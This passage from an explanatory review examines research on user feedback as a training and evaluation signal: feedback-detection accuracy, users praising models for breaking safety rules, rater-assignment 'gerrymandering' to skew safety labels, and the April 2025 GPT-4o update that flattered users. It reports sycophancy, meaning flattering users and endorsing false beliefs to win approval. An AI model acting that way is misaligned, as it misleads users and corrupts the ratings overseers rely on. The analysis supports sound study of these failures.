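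The counts also raise doubts about the tests. In the scored version of the fully labelled set, 184 of 274 messages contain feedback, which is 67 percent rather than 83. A further test used the prompt to distinguish praise, negative feedback and no feedback. Its accuracy was 55.4 percent, higher than on the simpler question of whether there was any feedback, which is impossible if both tests used the same messages. The averages for this test imply that only about a quarter of the messages contained feedback, in which case always answering "no feedback" would be right about 75 percent of the time. Always giving the same answer would therefore be more accurate than the prompt whichever mix is correct, but that answer would be "feedback" for one mix and "no feedback" for the other.

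The hand-picked set has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues describe it as containing only feedback, but their own prompt's score includes credit for 68 messages that contain none. The earlier project's prompt, their baseline, was scored on the same 107 messages with feedback but only 9 without. Its accuracy was 41.4 percent, about half that of the new prompt. The improvement is smaller on the 107 shared messages, where the earlier prompt found 48 and the new one found 74.

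### Praise for harmful replies

Liu and colleagues used their prompt to collect 1,000 messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 random ones from each of LMSYS and WildChat. A toxicity-scoring program rated the messages that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others. In the examples they read, the researchers found users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. Many LMSYS users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. The LMSYS messages that led to praise also had the lowest quality scores, averaging 0.18 against 0.31 for random messages. In WildChat, the messages that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones.

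Errors in the automatic labels weaken this evidence. In the fully labelled set, annotators agreed with only about 26 percent of the prompt's praise labels, so the samples probably contain many messages that aren't praise. The difference in toxicity may be larger or smaller than it appears. Still, the examples that the researchers read show that some users praise harmful replies, so a developer who treats praise as proof of a good reply will label some harmful replies as good.

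### Complaints that a model judge overlooks

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints help a model write better replies. GPT-4o mini rewrote replies that had drawn complaints, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. A reward model, which scores replies roughly as people would, then compared the two versions. On LMSYS, the reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher in 48 percent of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 19 percent when it was not. Training smaller models on the rewritten replies gave mixed results, and Liu and colleagues concluded that feedback is a noisy signal.

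Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who created the hand-picked set, disagree. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they argue that the fault lies with the automatic judges. They took good replies to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant one error in each, in four different ways. For example, it deleted the condition from a database command, so that the command erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. The model also wrote user feedback that pointed out the error with varying precision. Two models then tried to repair the replies, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone.

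| Repairing model | No feedback | Told only that something is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down helps much less than a written correction because it carries less information. With complaints from real conversations, Gemini fixed 89 percent of problems, up from 70 percent, and Qwen fixed 53 percent, up from 26 percent.

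For the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the better version. On the planted errors, it picked the corrected version in 54.6 percent of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had done the repairs and in 80.9 percent when Qwen had. On the real complaints, the figures were 34 and 54 percent. The same judge almost always picked an original reply over its corrupted copy, so it could detect an error when the rest of the text stayed the same. But two separately rewritten replies also differ in style, and they found that the judge is biased towards changes of style.

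These figures make the judge look somewhat worse than it is, because a tie counts as a mistake. The results for real complaints are also shaky, because a person's checks of whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed poorly with the model's (kappa 0.24), though they agreed well for planted errors (0.81). When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's repairs of planted errors, it was right 87.7 percent of the time on errors it could fix without help and 72.2 percent on errors it could fix only with feedback. A developer who has a model label the replies that users did not rate should therefore expect the most mistakes where a user would have known something the model did not.

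### Choosing who rates which reply

Even if all users rate replies honestly, the labels can be misleading because they depend on who rates which replies. Suppose Alice would call 60 percent of health replies and 10 percent of politics replies unsafe, while Bob would call 20 percent of health replies and 50 percent of politics replies unsafe. If Alice rates politics replies and Bob rates the same number of health replies, about 15 percent of the labels will be "unsafe". If they swap topics, the share rises to 55 percent. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" would have an F1 of 0.26 on the first set of labels and 0.71 on the second.

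Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested how far somebody could steer a model in this way. They used DICES, a dataset of people's judgments on whether chatbot replies are safe. In one design, each of 104 people rated three of 104 replies, and each reply had three raters with a fixed mix of men and women. A program assigned raters to get as many "unsafe" labels as possible, based only on how people had judged other replies in the past. The researchers then trained a small language model on these labels and ran it on new replies.

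This model flagged 63 percentage points more of the new replies as unsafe than models trained on neutral assignments did. In three other designs the increase was between 5 and 9 points, and the confidence interval included zero in the one with the most labels. Even models trained on different neutral assignments disagreed there, on an average of 13 percent of the new replies.

The method worked in both directions on Road, a dataset in which 48 people rated how hazardous traffic looked in short videos. Steering upwards raised the trained model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.5. The effect vanished when the researchers kept each person's history but shuffled which videos it referred to. The program therefore relied on each person's views about particular kinds of content, not merely on how strict or lenient they are.

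Fixing half of the assignments without using anyone's past ratings cut the gap between the upward and downward models from 7.0 points to 2.8. Requiring each person to rate a set number of videos of each kind also narrowed the gap on Road, but a similar rule did not help with the chatbot replies.

Users choose which answers to rate with a thumbs button, so the people who rate answers on a topic may differ from the people who ask about it. If the people who rate medical answers are mostly those who distrust them, an operator can't tell this from the number of ratings. The operator would have to compare the users who rated answers on each topic with everyone who asked about it.

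### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

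OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards the model already received for good replies in training. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

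OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model.

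The trial with users could not have been an independent check, because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and then score higher on the same kind of rating. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and may block a release on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

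Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a series of personal messages for the user to send. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the advice and regretted it, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, so the data do not prove that people prefer harmful answers. They do show that a thumbs-up records what a user thought at the time,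 so a classifier that predicts it perfectly can still miss the harm.
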